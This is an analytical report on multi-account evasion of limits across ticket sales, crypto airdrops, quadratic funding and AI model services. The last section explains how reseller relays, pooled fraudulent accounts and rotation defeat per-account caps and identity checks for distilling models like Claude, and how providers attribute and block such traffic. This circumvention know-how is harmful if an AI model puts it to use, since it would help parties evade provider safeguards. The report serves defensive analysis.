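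Named tickets and price caps aim to make resale unprofitable rather than keep extra identities out of the sale. The Glastonbury festival in England makes buyers register a photograph and prints it on the ticket, so a broker with 1,000 spare tickets has nobody to sell them to. A broker could still take orders in advance and enter the sale under customers' real names and photographs, but each customer would supply only one identity. Staff have to check identity at the gate, because if a ticket is only locked to an account on a phone app, the broker can sell the login. Honest buyers also need a way to return tickets at face value. Ireland has banned resale above face value for many large events since 2021, but enforcing such a cap requires policing private sales.

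Auctions have the best-measured results. The economists Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish compared Ticketmaster's auctions of concert tickets in the 2000s with resale prices on eBay. The auctions roughly doubled the performers' revenue and, on average, nearly eliminated the profit from reselling. They did this by charging fans close to the resale price, which artists who set low prices want to avoid.

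### Shopping agents

Some retailers have restricted AI agents that shop for customers. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has forbidden agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay permits them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser, and Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the same access as the customer.

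These rules decide whether an agent may shop, but they don't limit how many pairs or tickets its owner may buy. They mostly affect honest customers, because someone who already uses 1,000 false names will not declare an agent. A ban on automation also becomes a worse way to find evaders as more ordinary fans use agents to buy for them. An agent that buys its owner four tickets under a four-ticket limit takes no more than a fair share, although it could still break the BOTS Act by bypassing a queue.

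There is little public evidence that agents have made evasion of purchase limits more common. The brokers in the FTC's 2026 cases relied on people. REPS allegedly employed workers mostly in the Philippines, and Elite hired hundreds, many of them abroad. Replacing these workers with agents might not change profits much. If a worker earns $3 an hour and spends ten minutes on each purchase, the labour costs 50 cents, while eight tickets earned REPS about $52 on average. Agents may matter more for people who couldn't hire such a workforce or write their own software. They would still need an account, a card and a phone number for each false customer, so those remain the better place to enforce a limit.

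## Airdrops and votes in cryptocurrency projects

An airdrop is a free distribution of a cryptocurrency project's tokens, usually to people who have already used its service. Projects use airdrops to attract users and to spread voting power, because many tokens also let their holders vote on the project's decisions. Airdrops pay per wallet rather than per person, and software can create a new wallet instantly for free, so people have a reason to split their activity across many wallets. People who do this for a living are called farmers or hunters.

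### What 20 wallets could earn

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain it builds on. In March 2023 it offered 1.162 billion ARB tokens to past users. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications*, a wallet earned one point for each of 14 milestones on the main network, such as bringing in funds, making transactions in two different months or making more than four transactions. Points earned after an upgrade in August 2022 were worth half as much. Wallets with fewer than three points received nothing, those with three received 1,250 tokens, and those with 12 or more received 10,250.

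The table assumes that none of the wallets lost points for suspicious behaviour.

| How one party used Arbitrum | Points per wallet | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| One wallet, 101 small transactions over nine months | 8 | 4,250 |
| One wallet, the same, with more than $250,000 brought in and traded | 14 | 10,250 |
| 20 wallets, five small transactions each over two months | 3 | 25,000 |
| The same 20 wallets, all after the upgrade | 3 | 12,500 |

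The 20 wallets make about as many transactions as the first user but get almost six times as many tokens. They also get more than twice as many as the user who moved over $250,000.

When activity is measured in points, the formula discourages splitting, since six points in one wallet earned 3,250 tokens and three points in each of two wallets earned only 2,500 in total. But the first few points took very little time or money to earn, while later ones required months of use or large sums. The splitting test should therefore measure activity in a points system by the time and money it takes the user, not by points.

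ARB traded at about $1.40 soon after the launch, so even the minimum of 625 tokens was worth $875. That is more than 40 times the $20 one shop charged for a rented identity check. Farmers can still lose money, because they pay fees before they know whether a project will reward them. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) estimated the costs and rewards of groups reported to two other projects, Hop and LayerZero, and found that some made a loss.

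### How funding transfers link wallets

A blockchain's public record shows every transfer between wallets but not who owns them. A new wallet is empty, and it needs some of the network's currency to pay transaction fees before it can do anything. A farmer with 500 wallets therefore has to fund them all, and later has to gather the proceeds. Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum, used these transfers to link wallets:

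1. It removed exchanges, bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) and other shared services, which would have linked thousands of unrelated customers.
2. It drew a line between each wallet and the one that sent its first funds, and another to the one that received its last. It also made a second map from all the transfers of currency between wallets.
3. It grouped the wallets that these lines connected, and divided very large groups into more tightly connected communities.
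4. It looked for suspicious patterns, such as more than 20 wallets passing funds among themselves, or many wallets with one funder and similar activity.
5. Staff checked the results for false positives.

A farmer's wallets form a star on this map if the farmer funds them all from one source, and a chain if the farmer passes the same money from wallet to wallet. A parent who sends money to three children also creates a small star, which is one reason to ignore small groups.

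### Hop pays for reports

Hop, a bridge, planned its airdrop in 2022. Its developer, Hop Labs, spent two months looking for farmers and removed 10,253 of the 43,058 wallets that had qualified. It then gave the public two weeks to report others, and promised informers 25% of the tokens they saved, locked up for a year. Farmers who reported themselves first could also keep 25%.

Hop's formula multiplied a wallet's reward by one, two or three if the wallet had transferred at least $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. Three wallets that transferred $1,000 each got the same total multiplier as one wallet that transferred $3,000. But someone who transferred $30,000 got a multiplier of only three with one wallet, compared with a total of 30 if they transferred $1,000 from each of 30 wallets. A reward that rises in proportion to use can still encourage people to split their transfers among wallets if it is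 capped at a low level.

According to Shane Fontaine's *HOP Airdrop Sybil Hunter Distribution* (2023), the public reports saved almost 3.5 million tokens. Fontaine, a Hop co-founder, proposed to pay the informers a quarter of those tokens one year after the launch. CryptoRank's *Hop Protocol Proposes To Airdrop HOP Tokens To Thank 35 Hunter Addresses* gives the total payment as 869,566 tokens for 35 wallets, or about 24,800 each.

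Bounties also leave room for bribes. If an informer gets 25% of what a farmer would lose, both do better if the farmer pays the informer 30% of that amount to keep quiet. According to DL News, one investigator said that a person who admitted to controlling 35 wallets on his list had tried to bribe their way off it. A bribe is worth less to the farmer if other people can find the same wallets, because the farmer would have to pay all of them. Hop published its reports, which also let others see what informers had already found.

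When Arbitrum ran its own airdrop, it disqualified every wallet that Hop's programme had identified. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) calls reusing another project's list inappropriate, especially for accounts that people appear to operate by hand, because the evidence against them is weak without matching sequences of actions and regular transfers. Someone whom Hop had listed by mistake could lose a much larger reward at Arbitrum.

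### What Arbitrum's clustering missed

Arbitrum decided which wallets qualified for its airdrop using a "snapshot", a record of their activity up to 6 February 2023. About 2.3 million wallets had brought funds to Arbitrum by then. According to The Block, more than a million of them had carried out all their activity within two days. Arbitrum deducted a point for this, but a wallet that brought in funds and made 26 transactions in two days could still reach the three points needed to qualify.

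Nansen, a blockchain analysis company that helped design the airdrop, reports that 625,143 wallets qualified and that the project excluded about 135,000 as false. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* instead describes the project as having merged each cluster into a single recipient, which would have left an innocent group with one allocation to share rather than nothing.

The analysts X-explore and WuBlockchain estimated that another 148,595 false wallets had received 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the airdrop to users. If they are right, Arbitrum caught fewer than half. They identified four gaps:

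- Arbitrum tolerated groups of fewer than 20 wallets.
- It ignored links that ran through exchanges, bridges and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).
- It used no data from after the snapshot, although some farmers gathered their funds only then.
- It looked at Arbitrum and Ethereum, but not at other networks where the same wallets behaved identically.

The second gap arises because removing exchanges from the map can hide links between wallets. Over five days in August 2022, 2,997 wallets withdrew between 0.00114 and 0.00116 ether, about $2, from the same exchange wallet. They later received 1.83 million tokens. Using the same exchange is almost no evidence that wallets are linked, but the nearly identical sums make the evidence much stronger. People following the same online tutorial could also withdraw the same sum, so the project would still need to compare what the wallets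 did next.

X-explore and WuBlockchain used their own detection model, and nobody has confirmed their total. They also put 279,328 wallets in "same-person" groups because money moved among them, though friends or business partners can send each other money too. Nansen concedes that genuine and false wallets can leave identical traces.

The Arbitrum Foundation didn't consider asking for proof of personhood, because people could use the network without permission or a real name. It therefore had to rely on evidence about transfers, and it couldn't confidently classify a large number of wallets.

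### LayerZero asks farmers to confess

LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, combined confessions, its own analysis and a public bounty in 2024. Nearly six million wallets had used it.

| Date in 2024 | What LayerZero did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Took a snapshot of past activity | Later activity couldn't improve a wallet's claim |
| 3–17 May | Offered farmers 15% of their allocation if they reported themselves | Owners of more than 100,000 wallets did so |
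| Mid-May | Published a preliminary list of suspects | 803,093 wallets |
| 18–31 May | Offered informers 10% of the allocation of any further wallets | More than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours |
| June | Opened the airdrop | About 1.28 million wallets eligible |
| 25 July | Scheduled payment of the informers | Rewards sent to their wallets |

Under the offer in *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), farmers who confessed kept 15% of their airdrop, while those who stayed silent kept all of it, or nothing if they were caught. Confessing therefore made financial sense only for farmers who thought their chance of being caught was above 85%. Farmers could also confess to their most obvious wallets and stay silent about the rest, so the confessions don't reliably show how many wallets each farmer had.

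Adebajo reports in *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters* that LayerZero's first list had more than two million suspected Sybils. The company reviewed the list with Nansen and Chaos Labs, a risk management firm, and removed more than half of them. Those removals show how much the result depended on the analysts' thresholds.

LayerZero required informers to name at least 20 wallets, explain how they were linked and use a method with a low risk of catching real users. But filing was free, and the company received so many reports and appeals that it suspended submissions for a day or two. Chief executive Bryan Pellegrino suggested a bond of 0.02 ether, about $60, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024).

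A flat bond would have done little to discourage guesses. Suppose a report names 100 wallets that would each have received 25 tokens, and that a token is worth $3. The informer's 10% is worth $750. If LayerZero keeps the $60 bond when it rejects a report, guessing pays if the chance of success is above 7%. A bond for each wallet would work better, because a long speculative list would cost more than a short, careful one.

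LayerZero's definition of a false wallet was also disputable. It covered anyone who controlled many wallets for "industrial farming", but also anyone who had sent one cent back and forth, minted a worthless digital collectible to move it around, or used certain apps popular with farmers. A person with a single wallet could do any of the last three. The definition mixed a judgment about who controls a wallet with one about whether its activity deserves a reward.

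Qureshi, in *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop*, reports Pellegrino's estimate that roughly one million wallets were farming the airdrop and that excluding them returned almost ten million tokens to other users. If the smallest allocation was 25 tokens, ten million tokens would have covered at most 400,000 wallets. Most of the wallets he counted would then have received nothing anyway, so the number flagged overstates the effect of excluding them.

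LayerZero finally required everyone to donate ten cents per token to support Ethereum's developers before claiming. The donation was proportional to the number of tokens claimed, so it did nothing to discourage splitting a claim across many accounts.

### Wallets that had already passed a check

Linea, another network built on Ethereum, combined attestation with clustering before its 2025 airdrop. Users first earned points for activity and then completed a proof of humanity. Polk reports in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that 1,297,203 wallets remained after these steps, and that Nansen then searched them for wallets created only to exploit the airdrop. Linea therefore didn't treat passing the check as proof that each wallet had a different owner.

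The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a similar experience with a token it launched in 2022 for users who had completed its identity check. Staff in its risk department trained a model on 193,701 wallets from that airdrop, of which 23,240, or 12%, were labelled as false (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*).

Their method looks at each wallet's surroundings on the public record:

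1. It collects transfers up to two steps away in both directions, so it sees who funded the wallet's funder and where the money went next.
2. It measures when the wallet first received money for fees, made its first transaction, joined the airdrop activity and was last active.
3. It summarises the sums moved by the wallet and its neighbours, and counts their connections.
4. It feeds the resulting 75 features to LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees into one prediction.

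The dates were among the most useful features, because farmers tend to create, fund and use their wallets in quick succession. Balances also helped, since farmers often keep just enough in each wallet to qualify.

Of the wallets the model flagged, 94% were labelled false, and it flagged 92% of all the wallets labelled false. A clustering method from the company Trusta scored 80% and 82% on the same data. At the model's error rates, Binance would flag about 22,600 of the 193,701 wallets, including about 1,300 labelled honest.

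### Scores that may copy earlier rules

These figures measure agreement with labels that came partly from older detection methods. Binance's staff identified suspects by manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards and let them appeal. The staff then labelled a wallet false if its owner lost the appeal or never made one. Any farmer the first search missed was labelled honest, so a model that repeated the mistake would score better than one that caught the farmer. The staff also labelled an honest suspect's wallet false if the suspect didn't appeal.

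The appeals make these labels better than an unchecked list. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on features specific to its data and may not transfer directly to another airdrop. The model also had an advantage in the comparison with Trusta's method because it was trained on this airdrop's labels.

Li, Chen and Cai (2026), in *From Slang to Standards*, argue that the whole field has this problem. Each project decides for itself who counts as a hunter, so the same wallet may be labeled a hunter in one dataset and honest in another, and accuracy figures can't be compared. They asked experts to agree on a definition and arrived at 15 indicators. Eleven suggest farming, such as quickly gathering airdropped tokens in one place, and four suggest a genuine user, such as years of natural activity. A shared definition would make labels more consistent, but they could still be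 wrong if the experts share a mistaken belief about how farmers behave.

A project could get more independent labels by running its own wallets, or by paying volunteers to declare all of theirs in confidence. It could then test the detector on known links between wallets. Volunteers may not resemble professional farmers, but the labels wouldn't come from the detector's own rules.

### Votes and matched donations

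If each wallet gets one vote, someone with 10,000 tokens could turn one vote into 10,000 by moving each token to a separate wallet. Most large projects therefore give each token one vote, so that splitting gains nothing, and accept that rich holders have more influence.

Weighting votes by tokens doesn't remove the advantage someone gained by splitting into many wallets to collect an airdrop. X-explore and WuBlockchain attributed the 253 million tokens that went to wallets Arbitrum failed to screen out to at least 4,000 groups, or at most about 63,000 tokens per group on average. That is about six times the most that one wallet could receive, and the groups could vote with those tokens.

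Quadratic funding is much more exposed. Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software and other public goods, has used it since 2019 to divide a pool of matching money. For donations *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, a project's target is

(√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>2</sup>.

If ten people give $1 each, the target is $100, so the pool adds $90. If one person gives $10, the target is $10 and the pool adds nothing. The formula is meant to reward broad support, but one person can also get the $90 by giving $1 from each of ten wallets. Splitting the same $10 across 100 wallets raises the target to $1,000. When the pool is too small to pay every target, all the matches shrink, so the extra money comes out of honest projects' matches. Someone who donates to their own project also gets the original $10 back.

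Gitcoin first relied on attestations. Its Passport tool, introduced in 2022, let donors collect "stamps", such as a link to a GitHub account or an identity check, which added up to a score. Wallets with low scores attracted less matching money or none. No single stamp had to prove that a donor was unique, but a farmer had to collect a set for each wallet. Honest donors had to collect stamps too, and many people won't do that much work to give $1. Gitcoin later also used a model that evaluates a wallet by its transaction history. This requires no work from donors, but the model has little evidence to use when an honest donor's wallet is new.

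Its other defence changes the formula. In the example, the ten donors form 45 pairs, and each pair adds $2 to the match, for a total of $90. In 2019 Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed discounting a pair more heavily the more its two members' donations overlap. If each pair counted for a fifth as much, the match would fall from $90 to $18. In 2024 Gitcoin adopted a related rule, connection-oriented cluster matching, which gives less weight to support from donors who resemble one another and more to support that crosses groups.

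Such a rule doesn't have to decide whether ten wallets belong to one person. A mistake does less harm than a mistaken ban would, because the donors keep their votes at a lower weight. But the rule also discounts real communities whose members like the same projects, such as programmers who use the same language. A farmer can still try to make each wallet's donations look different, but this costs more money because the wallets have to support other people's projects too.

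### Users who count until the launch

Critics object that projects welcome farmers while they need impressive user numbers, then exclude them from the airdrop. X-explore and WuBlockchain, for example, think that projects in general need false users for popularity but fear that those users will sell their tokens immediately. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) treats farmed activity as something a platform buys, and notes that projects use it to build adoption and market traction.

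LayerZero's figures are consistent with the objection. Qureshi reports that its activity tripled in April 2023, after Arbitrum's airdrop, and that the project raised money that month at a valuation of $3 billion. The timing doesn't show that farmed activity influenced the investors. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) reports that daily messages later fell from 348,000 on the day before the snapshot to 31,000 on 17 June 2024. They then returned to about 300,000 around the launch, though people claiming and moving the new token may account for some of that.

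The projects reply that they filter to benefit real users. Hop's co-founder Chris Whinfrey told DL News that without filtering, a few farmers would have controlled most of the supply and real users would have received far less. LayerZero said it wanted to reward the people most likely to keep using the protocol. These are good reasons to exclude farmers from an airdrop, but they don't address the complaint about the earlier numbers. A project could address it by publishing user counts with and without suspected farmers from the start, and correcting old figures after a purge.

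### When to announce the rules

Farmers who know a project's airdrop criteria in advance can do exactly what earns the reward in as many wallets as they like. A project can instead announce the criteria afterwards and reward behaviour that people chose for other reasons, but this works best the first time. After Arbitrum published its milestones, for example, anyone hoping for the next airdrop could guess that regular transactions over several months would count.

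Keeping the prohibitions secret is also unfair. LayerZero named the apps and behaviour it considered illegitimate two days after the snapshot, when it was too late for users to act differently. A project can avoid this by announcing early that each person may receive only one allocation, and by explaining how it will treat extra wallets and how people can appeal. It can still keep the scoring formula secret until the snapshot.

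A project should also keep watching wallets after the snapshot, because later activity can reveal links between them even though it shouldn't earn anything. X-explore and WuBlockchain found one group of 198 wallets that gathered its funds only after Arbitrum's snapshot and received 174,375 tokens. Paying in instalments would give a project more time to find such groups, but honest users would also have to wait for their tokens.

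## Quotas and access rules on AI model services

Airdrop farmers open extra wallets to collect more tokens, but people who hold extra accounts with an AI provider may want any of five things. A measure that stops them from getting one may not stop them from getting the others.

### Five reasons to hold another account

| What the party wants | Accounts it needs | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
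| More free trials | Many, each used briefly | Make an account cost more than its trial would resell for |
| More use than one subscription allows | A few, all paid for | Sell extra use, or count one person's subscriptions together |
| Access from an excluded country | Perhaps only one | Check identity and ownership |
| A return after a ban | One at a time | Link the new account to the banned one |
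| Outputs for training a rival model | Hundreds or thousands | Trace the requests to one organisation |

A cap on each account does not stop a programmer in an excluded country who uses a single account moderately. Someone with three subscriptions, like the developer on Google's forum, evades the cap but has paid three times. The extra use can still cost the provider money if it priced the plan assuming that most subscribers would not use their full allowance.

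Free trials are worth money because users can resell them. Willison (2026) reports that resellers offer cheap access by abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots, and sometimes using stolen cards or chargebacks (paying by card, then getting the bank to reverse the payment). ChinaTalk found Chinese resellers selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price.

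Suppose a new account comes with $5 of free credit. At 10% of the official price, the credit resells for 50 cents. Verifying the account with an American phone number costs 26 cents on average, which leaves a profit of 24 cents before labour. Cutting the credit to $2 would make the American number unprofitable, but a British number at 10 cents would still leave a profit. A $1,000 credit for start-ups would resell for $100, enough to pay for five rented identity checks at $20 each. Checks should therefore get stricter as the free offer gets larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

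### How a reseller relay hides its customers

Many people who want cheap or forbidden access never open an account themselves. They buy it from a reseller relay, known in China as a "transfer station":

1. The operator gathers a pool of accounts from trials, stolen cards, stolen API keys or people paid to open them.
2. It issues its own keys to its customers.
3. When a customer sends a request, the relay forwards it through one of the accounts in the pool.
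4. The AI provider returns the answer to the relay, which passes it on and may keep a copy.
5. If the provider closes an account, the relay uses the others and adds a replacement.

Markovic (2026) explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the provider sees only the relay, not who or where its users are. The relay may spread one customer's requests over 100 accounts and send 100 customers' requests through one account, so the provider can't tell how much any customer uses by counting the requests on an account.

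Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that relayed messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account was registered with a randomly generated email address, and its customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

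Banning individual accounts does little to a large pool unless new accounts are expensive. Anthropic found one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider closed 1,000 of these accounts in a day, the network would lose about 5% of its capacity until it replaced them. The replacements would cost $500 at 50 cents per account, or $20,000 if each one needed a $20 identity check.

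Closing a whole pool may not be enough either. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Some of the accounts also carried requests from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had treated all the accounts' users as one party, it would have counted three competitors as one.

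Relays depend on a wider trade that, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, includes account farms, phone number suppliers, resellers of unused quotas, identity brokers and payment processors. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) adds that cryptocurrency helps the market work. Customers' payments to a relay don't appear in the AI provider's records, so the provider can't use them to link accounts.

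### 10,867 relays or 80,000

News reports in September 2026 gave different numbers of relay servers because they used counts that the security company Team Cymru made on different dates. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) gives 10,000, while Markovic's headline gives 80,000. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its total later grew to more than 80,000.

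The count of 80,000 relays is more recent, but Team Cymru's detailed findings cover the first 10,867. Markovic doesn't report how long the larger count took or how many of the 80,000 were running at once. If relays were counted by internet address, a relay that moved to a new address could be counted twice.

Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related programs by the same developer. A provider that learns to recognise those programs could find most of the known relays. But if Team Cymru found the relays by looking for those programs, it would have missed relays that use other software. Blocking hosting companies would achieve less, because the relays were spread over 457 networks and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them.

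The study is good evidence that a large relay market exists, and it comes from Team Cymru, which isn't one of the AI companies that complain about that market. It doesn't show what customers used the relays for. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's programming interface over the study period and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Automated mass querying could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary programming, because a coding agent often resends the earlier conversation and several files with each request. The researchers couldn't read the prompts or answers, and didn't claim to have confirmed distillation.

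### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Anthropic objects to people collecting outputs secretly, on a large scale and without permission, and in 2026 it accused seven Chinese companies of doing this.

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
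| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
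| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The June figures come from a letter to two US senators that attributed almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, as described in The Standard's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

The two Alibaba totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They also imply very different rates. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. If Alibaba kept to that rate from 1 May to 5 June, it made about 23 million exchanges, which leaves 128 million for the following eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba used Claude more than three times as heavily after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to it.

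Anthropic gave no figures for two of its September accusations. It accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries. No cap on SenseTime's own accounts could have prevented this, because other people had sent the requests. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a relay through a shell company to collect customers' conversations. Its evidence for that motive is that the relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence, since most people use such relays to reach foreign models and can get Chinese ones directly.

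### What a cap on each account could have caught

Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of a per-identity cap. The last column assumes a cap of 100 requests a day and no new accounts.

| Activity | Requests per day | Accounts | Average per account | Requests let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | Almost 30,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 | All |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 20,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 | All |
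| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 | About 26 | All |
| Zhipu, part of its campaign over ten days | 77,000 | 273 | About 280 | 27,300 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 | About 350,000 |

The cap would have caught only Zhipu's accounts, and Alibaba's accounts on its busiest day. Even then, it might have slowed the two companies only until they added more accounts. At 100 requests per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to send 3 million requests, and Anthropic's letter attributed almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba that spring. Zhipu would have needed about 770.

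A limit per minute would have done even less, because an account that spreads 860 requests evenly over a day sends one every 100 seconds. To affect the average Moonshot account, Anthropic would have had to allow fewer than six requests a day, which would make Claude useless to most paying customers. Even 100 a day is too few for many programmers, because a coding agent may send a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test.

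The averages are based on every account being active throughout and doing an equal share of the work, which is unlikely. If each of Moonshot's accounts had lasted one day before a new one replaced it, about 538 would have been active at a time, and each would have sent about 56 requests. If a few accounts sent most of the requests, a cap might have caught them. Anthropic says Zhipu "rotated" through its 273 accounts, so each was probably busier than average while in use. Anthropic also attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days, an average of about 1,100 per account per day if they all passed through those accounts.

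The figures may also leave out other customers' requests. Moonshot's accounts belonged to a relay network, and such networks often serve several customers through the same accounts, so each account may have sent far more than the six requests a day that came from Moonshot.

Adding up usage across accounts shows which customers are large, but not what they use the model for. Anthropic also found a company in China that used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps. It exchanged about 2.36 million messages with Claude in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day, which is more than five times the Moonshot traffic in the table. Nothing suggests it was training a model.

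### Trace the requests to an organisation

Anthropic mainly responds by attributing suspicious traffic to an organisation, so that it can act against all of the organisation's accounts together. In February it described several kinds of evidence for such attributions. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior employees. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans.

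Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise requests that look like distillation. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to such a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

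This method works poorly on the traffic Anthropic reported in September. According to the company, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved conversations for training. Such requests come from real people with different jobs and questions, so they don't repeat a template. Moonshot's averaged fewer than six per account per day. Neither the number of requests nor their wording would look unusual on any one account, so the provider has to rely on links between the accounts.

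Identity checks are another defence. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when they show signs of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Relays can get past these checks by paying people to open accounts.

A provider can also make each answer less useful to a distiller. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved conversations less valuable as training data. This lowers *v*, the value of each request in the formula *vc*/*h*, so even an undetected account is worth less to its holder. But honest customers who want to check Claude's reasoning also get only the summary.

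In one case reported by Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, by distillation, but gave up after the model's protections spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to collecting answers from an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the relay market as something Chinese AI companies designed for distillation. It says those few companies are customers of a much larger market that serves ordinary developers. A forum post, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, also attributes the market to the bans on access. If they are right, the regional rules push ordinary developers onto relays, where their traffic hides the distillers' traffic. Selling to ordinary Chinese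 developers directly would draw many of them away from relays and make the remaining traffic easier to examine. But it would defeat the purpose of the rules, which Anthropic adopted for national security reasons.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

Anthropic's competitors describe similar campaigns. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had hidden their access behind other companies' routers. Google's threat researchers reported attempts to distil Gemini models and found that such attacks had increased over the previous year.

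The companies exclude different customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that OpenAI and Google have supplied Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which Anthropic's ownership rule would bar. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its terms, but in June 2026 it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. A provider that judges companies by their conduct can keep serving subsidiaries that follow its terms, but it has to detect distillation before it can act.

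### Compare signals between companies

A distiller that uses several AI providers can avoid standing out at any one of them. Zhipu, for example, allegedly collected answers from another company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation that breaks their terms. Anthropic also exchanges technical indicators, such as the features that identify an account network, with cloud companies and the authorities. In some of its February cases, other companies had seen the same actors behave in the same way, which helped Anthropic identify them. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it had found.

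Anthropic believes antitrust rules make it harder for American AI companies to share information with one another, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In a June letter, the company asked Congress to make such sharing easier.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a customer to a relay and the others ban the customer without checking, the customer loses access to every major model. Arbitrum took this risk when it reused Hop's list of suspected airdrop farmers. A provider can reduce the risk by treating another company's indicator as a reason to examine an account, and banning the account only if the provider's own records support the suspicion. Providers can also leave customers' conversations out of the shared data, since an address or a coded card number is often enough to find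 a match.

### What governments can add

Providers can close accounts, but a company that loses only accounts has little reason to stop. Just Security argues that Chinese AI companies expect large benefits from distillation and almost no penalty.

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum that described industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). It promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. *US Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, in the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, doubted that the plan would frighten anyone. Alibaba's alleged spring campaign had started only the day before the memorandum, and Anthropic pointed out in its letter that nearly all of it came afterwards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba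 Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation that could lead to sanctions, and in September three American security agencies published a joint warning.

Just Security proposes escalating penalties. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. Sanctions on relay operators and responsible individuals could follow, and finally a full block on the companies. Companies can evade a listing as users evade a cap on accounts, by creating new identities, and listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one was suspended until November 2026 under a trade truce.

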